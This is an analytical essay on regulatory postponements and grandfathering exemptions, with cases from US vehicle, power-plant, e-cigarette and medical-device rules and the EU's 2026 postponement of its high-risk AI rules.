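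Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's fear that carmakers would be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore to sell them legally. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that objected to the delay, found it puzzling because the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. Based on NHTSA's original estimate, two more years of cars built to the old standard would lead to about 720 extra deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The number will be lower if carmakers improve their systems anyway.

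ProPublica identified 30 actions by the Department of Transportation under the second Trump administration that current and former officials and safety advocates considered contrary to the department's safety mission. Some were outright cancellations rather than delays. For example, the department ended a plan to limit the speed of heavy trucks, which it had once estimated could prevent up to 500 deaths a year. That plan was still a proposal, so the department didn't have to undo a finished rule. ProPublica also found 32 political appointees with ties to industry, though it noted that many of the changes came with lengthy justifications. A department spokesman rejected ProPublica's account and said that "safety comes first".

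### The side-impact test for child seats

In 2000 Congress told the Department of Transportation to look at how well car seats protect children in side-impact crashes. The only crash test American manufacturers had to run on their seats was a simulated frontal one. Side impacts are less common but more dangerous, because the door can be pushed into the child's head.

NHTSA started work soon afterwards, and at first its problems had little to do with lobbying. Porat explains in *The car seat industry helped delay a child safety regulation* that the agency lacked good data on how children were hurt, and had no child-sized dummy that could measure the forces in a side impact. In 2012 Congress ordered the agency to finish a standard by 2014. NHTSA published a proposal in January 2014, covering seats for children up to 40 pounds.

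The industry then asked NHTSA to wait. In October 2014 Dorel Juvenile, a large manufacturer, wrote that introducing a new side-impact test and an updated frontal test at different times would be disruptive, and that it would prefer to have both together. Wanting to test a product once instead of twice is sensible, but NHTSA had not yet proposed the frontal update, so the request meant holding back a drafted rule for one that didn't exist. The manufacturers' trade association added that so many tests would be an "undue burden" and raise prices.

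NHTSA missed the 2014 deadline and repeatedly postponed its own target date, eventually to March 2020. It publicly said that it needed more research and data analysis, though earlier updates had listed the reason as "N/A". Courts are most likely to order an agency to act when it has missed a statutory deadline, yet nobody had sued. Rena Steinzor, a professor of administrative law, told Porat that she didn't understand why, unless advocates feared that the agency's leadership at the time would respond with a very weak rule.

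The rule began to progress again after it attracted public attention. In 2020 ProPublica and CBS News reported that some booster seats had passed their makers' own side-impact tests even though the dummies were thrown about violently. CBS News' *After missing its own deadline, NHTSA announces side-impact crash-test standard* (2022) reports that a House committee investigated and concluded that manufacturers had misled parents about this testing. In July 2021 the attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia demanded a standard. NHTSA issued it in June 2022, with a test simulating a 30-mph side impact and a compliance date of 30 June 2025. The change of administration in 2021 may have helped as much as the publicity.

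Manufacturers now had three years to comply with the side-impact standard. NHTSA finished the frontal update in December 2023, and manufacturers petitioned it to align the two compliance dates. NHTSA (2024) granted the petition in part. On 30 May 2025, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025) proposed to move the side-impact date to 5 December 2026, when the frontal update would also become compulsory. It also proposed to exempt seats made only for school buses.

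The agency had left itself no time to do this in the normal way, since the public had until 30 June to comment and the standard became binding the same day. NHTSA therefore announced that it would not enforce the standard until it had published a final decision. The original compliance date remained the law, but manufacturers could ignore it without penalty. Declining to enforce a standard is legally much safer for an agency than the postponements that courts struck down in 2017 and 2018, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they can't review a decision not to enforce.

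NHTSA's reasons deserve some weight. Almost every seat on the market needed new tests at once, and test facilities were short of capacity. According to petitions cited in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New car seat regulations are coming*, small manufacturers had no test sleds of their own. If some companies had stopped production, parents might have had fewer seats to choose from, and a child is safer in an older seat than in none. However, NHTSA relied in its notice on what manufacturers and other interested parties had told it. It did not estimate how many seats would disappear or explain why three years had not been enough to book the tests. Jalopnik's *Car Seat Manufacturers Face New Testing Regulations To Keep Kids Safer* (2026) also points out that many American seats already had some side protection to meet European standards.

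As late as November 2025, the National Child Passenger Safety Board's *FMVSS 213 Updates* (2025) listed the compliance date as "to be determined". The Colorado department, Jalopnik and Ahne's *New Car Seat Safety Standards Are Coming to North Dakota December 5th* (2026) have since given it as 5 December 2026. Both tests become compulsory on that day, the arrangement Dorel requested in 2014.

The whole process took 26 years. It took more than 21 years to reach a final rule, and the lead-in period took three more. The postponement, which was the subject of the 2017 and 2018 rulings, added only 17 months.

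## Phase-ins and exemptions for products already on the market

The side-impact standard for child seats applies to seats made on or after its compliance date. Parents can keep using an older seat until it wears out or expires, so for years after December 2026 some children will ride in seats that never had to pass the test. Most product standards work this way, and the old products often go out of use quickly enough. But a rule can also exempt old products for decades, and much of its protection then arrives long after the compliance date.

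### Why duties often start in steps

Phase-ins usually have ordinary reasons. A carmaker redesigns each model every few years, and adding equipment during a redesign is much cheaper than doing it halfway through a production run. If every manufacturer needs tests at once, laboratories can't keep up, as the child-seat makers complained. Small firms also have to spread the cost of testing over fewer sales. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking gave small-volume carmakers a year longer than large ones.

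A phase-in can achieve less than its schedule suggests. EPA's standard for diesel truck engines from model year 2007 cut the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) from 2.4 to 0.2 grams per horsepower-hour. Half of new engines had to meet the limit from 2007 to 2009, and all from 2010. Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* that most manufacturers used the rule's averaging provisions to build all their engines to about 1.2 grams instead. That was half the old limit, but it let manufacturers do without the exhaust equipment needed for the final limit until 2010, so truck owners gained little experience with it during the phase-in.

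### How long an exemption lasts

If a rule permanently exempts existing products, the market comes to meet the standard only as fast as firms replace those products. Suppose 100 exempt products are on the market at the compliance date, and each year firms replace 10% of the remaining ones with products that meet the rule. About 90 exempt products remain after one year, 59 after five years, and 35 after ten. Half are gone after about six and a half years.

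The exemption can also change how firms behave, as the table shows.

| Exempt products on the market | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace 10% a year | 90 | 59 | 35 |
| The exemption slows replacement to 5% a year | 95 | 77 | 60 |
| Firms launch 20 extra products just before the date | 108 | 71 | 42 |
| Both | 114 | 93 | 72 |
| Replacements inherit the exemption | 100 | 100 | 100 |

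An end date for the exemption would bring every row to zero on that day. California did something close to this with diesel trucks and buses already on the road. According to Kirchstetter (2024), the state first required engines from model years 1996 to 1999 to have particle filters by January 2012. By January 2023 it required nearly all trucks and buses to have engines from 2010 or later.

### Why legislators spare existing products

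Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviews the arguments for treating old and new equipment differently. It is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, at least in the short term. It also seems unfair to change the rules for someone who has already invested, although a newcomer who has to meet the stricter standard may find the different treatment unfair.

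Politics also favours exemptions, because owners of existing equipment are easier to organise than future buyers, and an unbuilt factory has no workers to write to their legislators. In the 1960s, California car owners defeated a requirement to retrofit their cars.

Existing firms may welcome a strict standard if it applies only to newcomers, because it makes entering the market or expanding more expensive. Stavins adds that environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants as a sign of progress. An exemption can therefore be both corrosive and entry-barrier capture, even if no firm publicly opposes the standard.

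### Keeping old equipment longer

An owner replaces a machine when keeping it costs more than buying and running a new one. Suppose a new machine costs $100,000 a year, including the purchase price spread over its life. The old one costs $80,000 now and $5,000 more each year. The owner will replace it after four years. If a new rule adds $20,000 a year to the cost of new machines only, the owner will wait eight years.

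Stavins sets out the same logic for a competitive market. Firms add machines until the last one only just pays for itself:

*M* = ∫₀ᵀ [*R* − *u*(*t*)] e^(−*rt*) d*t*

*M* is the price of a new machine, *R* is its yearly revenue after costs other than upkeep, and *u*(*t*) is its upkeep at age *t*. The owner scraps the machine at age *T*, when upkeep has risen to equal revenue, so *u*(*T*) = *R*. A rule that raises *M* discourages firms from buying new machines until scarcity raises *R*. Owners then keep every machine longer, so *T* rises.

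A stricter standard for new machines can temporarily increase total pollution if new machines would have been cleaner than old ones even without it. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht tested this for the American car emission standards of 1981. He estimated how much the standards added to the cost of a car and how sales and scrapping respond to prices. From these estimates he calculated that new car sales would be 2% to 5% lower over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, though nitrogen oxides would fall throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% lower than without the standards and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower. The increase was short-lived because cars wear out fairly quickly. Stavins warns that it can last much longer for power plants and buildings.

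### American power plants since 1977

In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permitting programme for new industrial plants and for old ones that undergo major changes. A new coal boiler above 73 megawatts that produced electricity for sale had to remove up to 90% of its sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs and causes acid rain. In practice this required a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gases. EPA estimated the capital cost at $25 million to $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Existing boilers were exempt from the federal requirement.

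Legislators expected the exemption to fade as old boilers reached the end of their lives, which was then thought to take about 30 years. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

To find out how much of this the exemption explained, they used records of 1,238 boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017. They compared boilers that were originally exempt with those that were not, adjusting for age, size, location, fuel, and state and federal sulphur rules. An exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year. Because few boilers retire in any given year, that difference amounted to 84% of the average retirement rate. Exempt boilers also ran for 787 more hours a year and emitted more sulphur dioxide per hour. The effects were weaker in states with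 strict sulphur rules of their own.

The result depends heavily on those adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have retired, because they were older. Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining bias makes their estimates too low, since newer boilers used better technology and should have lasted longer anyway. This is reasonable, but the effect of exempting old boilers is hard to separate from the other effects of age.

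They also roughly estimated the damage. In 1998, the worst year, boilers that predated the programme emitted 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide, and would have emitted 1.6 million tons less if it had covered them. The estimated harm was $65 billion in 2000 dollars. This assumes that other plants would not have emitted any of those tons instead. But many large boilers were by then in a national trading scheme, so owners who cut their emissions could have sold the spare permits to other plants. The harm fell in later years as other rules tightened.

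Earlier research is mixed. Stavins cites an analysis of 1969 to 1983 in which environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22%, but the added age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. Bialek and colleagues cite another study that found no effect on the age of commercial printing and paint factories. The evidence that exemptions keep old plants running is strongest for coal boilers, where new equipment was very expensive and old equipment could last for decades.

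A plant was supposed to lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. (The EU's AI Act similarly exempts many existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly.) The rule should have closed the gap over time, but its effect depended on how regulators distinguished modifications from routine maintenance, and for years they seldom enforced it. Bialek and colleagues recount evidence from a court case against Duke Energy, some of whose exempt plants had deteriorated so far by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Instead of scrapping them, the company replaced or redesigned boiler parts between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the generating unit.

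Enforcement became stricter in November 1999, when the Justice Department sued seven utilities for violating the programme (Congressional Research Service, *Air Quality and Electricity*, 2000). In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram found that owners then invested less in plants that risked losing their exemption, with no discernible effect on emissions. Because owners could protect an exemption by leaving a plant alone, they had a reason not to make it more efficient. Stavins prefers a cap on total emissions with tradable permits, which would give old and new plants the same incentive to cut pollution.

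### Buying trucks before the standard

The 2007 truck-engine standard is the best-studied case of buyers purchasing early to beat a compliance date. EPA finalised it in 2001, which gave haulage companies more than five years to plan. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) reports that EPA expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Some analysts openly advised companies to buy early.

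Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015, using oil prices, economic output, the year and the season. They then compared the predictions with actual sales around the compliance date. Sales exceeded the predictions by several thousand trucks a month just before the date and fell short by about as much afterwards, which suggests that buyers moved their purchases forward without buying more trucks overall. The published version (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins 2018) put the total at 31,164 early purchases and the environmental damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. Early buying also has a benefit, because the extra trucks push the oldest and dirtiest ones off the road.

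Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar effect with the 2004 standards, whose deadline EPA had brought forward. American and Canadian heavy-truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before manufacturers had to comply.

The size of the 2007 rush is disputed. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey that put early purchases at 104,077, more than three times the later estimate by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins. Freeman and colleagues, in a study commissioned by three environmental groups, found unusually high sales in 2006 but no matching slump in 2007, and attributed the pattern to other causes. They included medium trucks as well as heavy ones, which could hide a rush confined to the heaviest class. But they also note that truck sales tend to fall before a recession, and one began at the end of 2007. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins adjusted for economic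 output, though this may not fully capture buyers' expectations. Their middle estimate deserves more weight than the dealers' figure because they worked for the environmental group EDF, which had no obvious interest in showing that emission standards disrupt the market.

*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) replaced the assumptions in EPA's emissions model with what had actually happened and found that early buying had a minimal effect on emissions in 2022. EPA's largest error was to assume that owners would scrap old trucks sooner than they did. This shows how easily a regulator can overestimate how fast an exempt fleet disappears. It doesn't prove that the standard kept old trucks on the road, because EPA would have made the same error without the standard.

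Another tightening of the NOx limit, for model year 2027, set off a new rush to order trucks early. FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (2026) reports that orders for heavy trucks in the first eight months of 2026 were 111% higher than a year earlier, and that manufacturers had no production slots left for the year. The increase looks larger because tariffs and uncertainty about the rule had depressed orders in 2025. Guthrie (2026), in *FTR*, describes the early buying as moderate and cites higher freight rates and the need to replace old trucks as other reasons for the orders.

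In July 2026, EPA proposed keeping the rule's NOx limit but delaying its requirements for longer warranties and for engines to stay clean over a longer life (Lockridge, *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty*, 2026). An analyst quoted by Guthrie says manufacturers could also keep building current engines indefinitely by paying a penalty on each one. FleetOwner puts the likely penalty at $6,000 to $7,000 per engine, compared with $8,000 to $12,000 for a compliant engine and related equipment. At those prices, the old technology would still be cheaper after the compliance date, so buyers would have less need to rush to buy before it. EPA had still not settled the matter when November's truck orders came in (FleetOwner, *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*, 2026).

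Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in new standards or rewarding firms that comply early, so that buyers don't face a sudden jump in price. A phase-in leaves dirtier products on sale for longer, so it is worth using only where a rush would do more harm.

### The postponed review of e-cigarettes

Truck buyers knew what the old engines emitted. But when a rule requires an agency to evaluate a product before sale, exempting existing products means that people use them before the agency has finished evaluating them.

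The US Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires FDA to review any tobacco product that was not on the market on 15 February 2007. The manufacturer has to show that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. Few e-cigarettes were on sale by that date, but the law did not automatically cover them. FDA extended its authority to them in a rule that took effect in August 2016. Products already on sale could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were due by August 2018, and generally for one more year while FDA reviewed them.

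In August 2017 the FDA postponed the application deadline for e-cigarettes to August 2022. It also let products stay on sale for as long as their review took, dropping the earlier one-year limit. The agency said it needed time to write clearer rules for applications, and that e-cigarettes might help adults give up cigarettes. Both were real considerations, but in the meantime companies did not have to show that their products met the legal test.

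The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, and in May 2019 a federal court in Maryland overturned the postponement in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. FDA*. FDA had argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion, as NHTSA later did for child seats. The judge held that suspending the review requirement for all products for years exceeded that discretion, and that FDA should have asked for public comment. In July he ordered that applications be filed within ten months and allowed products to stay on sale for up to a year during review. The deadline was later postponed to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic.

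Youth use had risen sharply by then. In the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019. The postponement alone doesn't explain this rise, because under the original schedule existing products could have stayed on sale until August 2019, after the 2018 and 2019 surveys had ended. Juul, the brand most associated with the increase, had been on sale since 2015. An approaching deadline might have made manufacturers more cautious about flavours and advertising, but the survey can't show whether it would have.

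E-cigarette use fell to 19.6% in early 2020, before the new application date. Other changes by then included an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping (mostly of cannabis products), Juul's withdrawal of most of its flavours, and a federal law raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. By 2024 the share was 7.8%.

The review itself went slowly. Manufacturers submitted applications for more than six million products, and FDA rejected most of them within a year. But it missed the court's September 2021 target for several of the best-selling brands, and authorised its first e-cigarette only that October. It ordered Juul off the market in June 2022, suspended the order within two weeks, and authorised Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol refills in July 2025, ten years after Juul went on sale. In authorising Juul, FDA judged that the benefits to adult smokers outweighed the risk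 to young people. An earlier review might therefore not have removed Juul from the market, but it could have imposed conditions on its marketing before millions of teenagers had tried the product.

### Medical devices from before 1976

American law on medical devices extended the exemption to replacements, as in the last row of the table. In May 1976 Congress gave the FDA the power to review devices before sale and told it to sort them into three classes by risk. Class III, the highest, includes devices that support life or could cause serious injury. Manufacturers normally have to provide evidence, usually from clinical studies, that these devices are safe and effective. High-risk devices already on the market could stay there until the FDA called for that evidence, one type of device at a time.

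Congress also let a manufacturer sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to one from before the law. This gave everyone the easier route. Otherwise, established companies could have kept selling old designs while newcomers paid for full trials. A later device could in turn qualify by being equivalent to the newer one, so manufacturers could keep using the exemption even after the original product was no longer sold.

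FDA was slow to call for the missing evidence. In 1990 Congress ordered it to decide by the end of 1995 whether each remaining device type belonged in Class III, and then to schedule full reviews for those that did. GAO reported in January 2009 that FDA had still not finished. In the five years to September 2007, FDA had cleared 228 high-risk devices through the easier route, and about 20 types could still use it.

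The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 let some types of high-risk device already on the market, and new devices equivalent to them, be sold without full review until FDA ordered it. Artificial hips with a metal ball and a metal socket were among them. FDA cleared one such hip, the DePuy ASR, as equivalent to earlier devices. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received one by August 2010, when the manufacturer recalled it after British data showed that roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. A full review would have required better evidence before sale, although a two-year trial might not have revealed failures that took longer to appear. FDA ordered full reviews for metal-on-metal hips in February 2016, almost 40 years after the law passed.

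The delay alone is not evidence that device makers captured FDA. For each type of device, the agency had to gather evidence, consult experts and answer comments, and it eventually moved several types to a lower-risk class that did not require full review. But manufacturers had little reason to press the agency to move faster. Until FDA acted on a type of device, they and any competitor with a similar product could keep selling it without paying for the trials.

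## Laws that wait for technical standards: the EU rules on high-risk AI

Makers of old medical devices kept their exemption for as long as FDA was slow to call for evidence. In the European Union, firms can gain time in a similar way when a technical committee is slow to write standards. EU product laws state broad duties and leave the details to these standards. If a standard isn't ready when the duty is due to start, firms can argue that they don't know what the law requires, and they may well be right. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk AI largely for this reason. The postponement took effect six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

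### How a law comes to depend on a standard

If the EU had passed the tip-over law for heaters, it would probably have required only that a heater not start a fire when it falls over. A standards committee would then have worked out the angle at which the switch must trip and how to test it. A manufacturer whose heater passed the test could assume that it complied with the law, and an inspector who disagreed would have to show why. The manufacturer could instead prove in some other way that its heater was safe, but that would be riskier and probably more expensive.

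The EU has legislated like this since 1985. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks a recognised standards body for a standard. Experts from companies and other organisations draft it, while Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission then checks that the finished standard covers the law's requirements and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows such a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the law.

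The legislature sets the compliance date, and the Commission sets a separate deadline for the standard. But the standards bodies pay no fine for missing that deadline, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. If the standard is late, the Commission can let the duty to comply start anyway, write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, or ask the legislature for a postponement.

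The AI Act of 2024 relies on this procedure for two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in eight areas that include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. A typical example is software that screens job applications. The second covers AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Suppliers (the Act calls them providers) must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, and make their systems accurate and open to human oversight. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), an article for businesses, companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

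It is harder to write a test for these duties than for a heater's tipping angle. The Act requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't say how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, cites researchers who found that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. Some delay was therefore likely even if everyone on the committee wanted to finish.

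### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards institutes, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Legislators published the final law more than a year later, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change.

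*AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service has since updated, records that CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards. The first, in April 2025, would have given suppliers about 15 months to use the standards before the first compliance date, 2 August 2026. In June the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act and extended the deadline to August 2025.

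The Commission knew how far the standards had progressed. By February 2025 about a dozen of its officials had reviewed all the drafts, and seven of its staff were registered as observers on the committee. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shortcuts for the most delayed drafts, including publication without the usual final vote if an earlier vote succeeded. Skipping the final vote saves months but gives national institutes one less chance to object.

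The first harmonised standard appeared a year later. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, more than two months after the original compliance date. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a supplier uses to organise and document its work. A supplier of hiring software could now set up those procedures with some confidence, but the other standards, including those for data and human oversight, were still in development.

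### From a conditional start to fixed dates

By then the EU had changed the law. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the compliance periods would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate help were available. Suppliers of AI for the listed uses would then have had six months to comply, and makers of regulated products twelve. The proposal also set final deadlines in case the confirmation came late.

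Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, dropped the condition and turned the long-stop dates into fixed ones.

| High-risk systems | Original compliance date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

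The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the regulation, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. Parliament's record of its position also shows its June vote (European Parliament (2026)). The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The research service's timeline dates the adoption to 29 May, which appears to be a mistake.

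The postponement added 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for products. Suppliers of hiring software now have 40 months to prepare from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, up from 24 under the original law.

The Commission's proposal could have brought the rules into force earlier than the final law, but only if the Commission had confirmed that the support was available before 2 June 2027 for the listed uses and before 2 August 2027 for products. With one harmonised standard finished by late October 2026, neither was certain. Parliament and the Council therefore gave up a chance of earlier protection, though that chance may have been small.

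In return, the legislators removed an opportunity for further lobbying. Under the proposal, anyone who wanted more time could have lobbied the Commission over whether the support was adequate, or lobbied the standards committee, up to the long-stop date. Companies might also have had only six months' notice of the compliance date. Under the final law, a late standard changes that date only if the legislature acts again. The last amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, even though the legislators regarded it as urgent.

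They could still come under pressure to do so. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the legislators wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the recitals set no penalty for delay. The regulation also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how suppliers should monitor systems after sale. Even if the Commission meets that deadline, suppliers of the listed uses will have only three months to apply the guidance.

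### Systems that are already on the market

Under Article 111 of the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system that went on sale before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Exemptions like this keep useful systems from being switched off when new rules take effect. But postponing the compliance date also moved the cut-off for the exemption, so more systems now qualify. Under the original timetable, hiring software launched in September 2026 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it may never have to, as long as its supplier doesn't significantly change the design.

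According to the recitals, if a supplier has lawfully put one unit of a model on the EU market before the compliance date, the exemption lets it keep selling that model without additional certification. A company could therefore sell its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 and to a thousand more over the following years. The EU exemption is still narrower than the American one for medical devices, which also covered competitors' equivalent products.

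To illustrate with the heater maker's figures, a 16-month delay would save it about $35 million. If its product then stayed exempt for another five years, the total saving would be about $139 million, four times as much. Five years is probably too long an assumption for most AI systems, because few software companies could leave a product unchanged for that long without losing customers. It is more plausible for AI inside a lift or a piece of medical equipment.

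Much depends on what counts as a significant change. Retraining a hiring tool on last year's applications might leave its design intact, but replacing its underlying model probably would not. Many updates will fall between the two, and suppliers have reason to describe them as minor. They also have reason to avoid real improvements, including ones that would make a system fairer, if these would trigger the full set of duties. American power companies faced the same incentive under New Source Review.

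The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This date is unchanged from the original Act. A welfare office's system for assessing claims will therefore have to meet the rules, while an equally old system that a private company uses to choose staff may not have to. FPF (2026), a timeline by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a further date, 31 December 2030, for AI components of certain large EU databases.

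### Who wrote the standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of the people on their AI committee, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

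Corporate experts and consultants may be more likely than civil servants or campaigners to advertise their committee work online, so the count could overstate their share. It also doesn't show how much anyone contributed. But in its written answer to the group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that far more experts in fundamental rights were taking part than for other product safety laws, and named the European trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights and several others.

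Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for US companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM, while more than half worked for European ones. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. This is possible because a multinational can join the national standards institute of every country where it has a branch.

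This is evidence of influence over what the standards contain. Corporate Europe Observatory mainly complained that large companies wanted light requirements that would be hard to enforce. It didn't show that the companies slowed the committee down, and some of them had good reason to want the committee to finish, since a lenient standard protects a company legally only after the EU has adopted it. Adding more campaigners and academics, as the group wanted, could also slow agreement, though it might well produce a better standard.

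The minutes of the meetings might show whether anyone deliberately caused delay, but outsiders can't read them. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for some minutes and for the experts' affiliations, and in July it complained to the Ombudsman. In August the Commission replied that it didn't receive or hold the documents, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

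### Who asked for more time

The lobbying for a postponement was much more visible. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called for a pause. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause that would cover the high-risk rules. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the same week. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, said that the high-risk stage should wait until the EU better understood its drawbacks. The Commission proposed its conditional start two months later.

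The companies clearly acted to obtain a delay, which is one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is less clear that they caused it. After the Commission refused a delay in July and before it proposed one in November, CEN and CENELEC missed their second deadline, which gave the Commission a new reason to change its mind. Draghi's speech shows that a delay also had support outside the companies that stood to benefit.

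Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, reported in October 2025 that technology companies and their associations were spending about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. This total covers every digital issue, so it shows the size of the industry's resources but not how much it spent lobbying for the postponement.

Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that 66% of the meetings on AI involving members of the European Parliament in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% from 2019 to 2022. Parliament was negotiating the original Act in 2023. The figures don't show whether companies wanted weaker rules or clearer ones.

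### The case for postponing

The Commission argued that suppliers could not reasonably comply without knowing what compliance required. A company facing the August 2026 date would have had to decide for itself how representative its data should be and how a person should supervise the system. If it guessed wrong, it risked a fine, and if the standard later required something else, it would have had to redo the work. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to make such guesses, but a small one may withdraw its product instead. The Mondaq article also called the original date unrealistic for many businesses, though law firms write such articles for the companies that have to comply.

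Like the standards, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were late. The Act required them by February 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a draft only on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 June, less than six weeks before the compliance date for the listed uses.

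The draft shows why suppliers needed the guidelines. It says that software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently can be a safety component, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide. A manufacturer that thought of the software as an energy-saving feature might not have expected this. In July the legislators also amended the definition of a safety component, so even suppliers who had read the draft carefully had to check it again.

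National governments were also late in naming the authorities that supervise the Act, which they should have done by August 2025. The legislators cite this delay as another reason for the postponement. Until a country names its authorities, nobody there can inspect a system or answer a supplier's questions. Some governments were also late in approving outside assessors, which created an obstacle for products whose safety laws require an independent assessment.

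For some biometric systems, the missing standards could have made compliance impossible. The Act lets suppliers assess these systems themselves if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If neither exists, suppliers have to use an outside assessor. A supplier could not have sold its system legally if no approved assessor was available in its own country or elsewhere.

The case for delay is weaker for most other listed uses. Suppliers of hiring software assess their own systems with or without a standard, and following the standard is voluntary. They lacked certainty, which is valuable, but they could have taken reasonable steps to comply and documented their choices. Regulators could have treated honest mistakes leniently in the first year.

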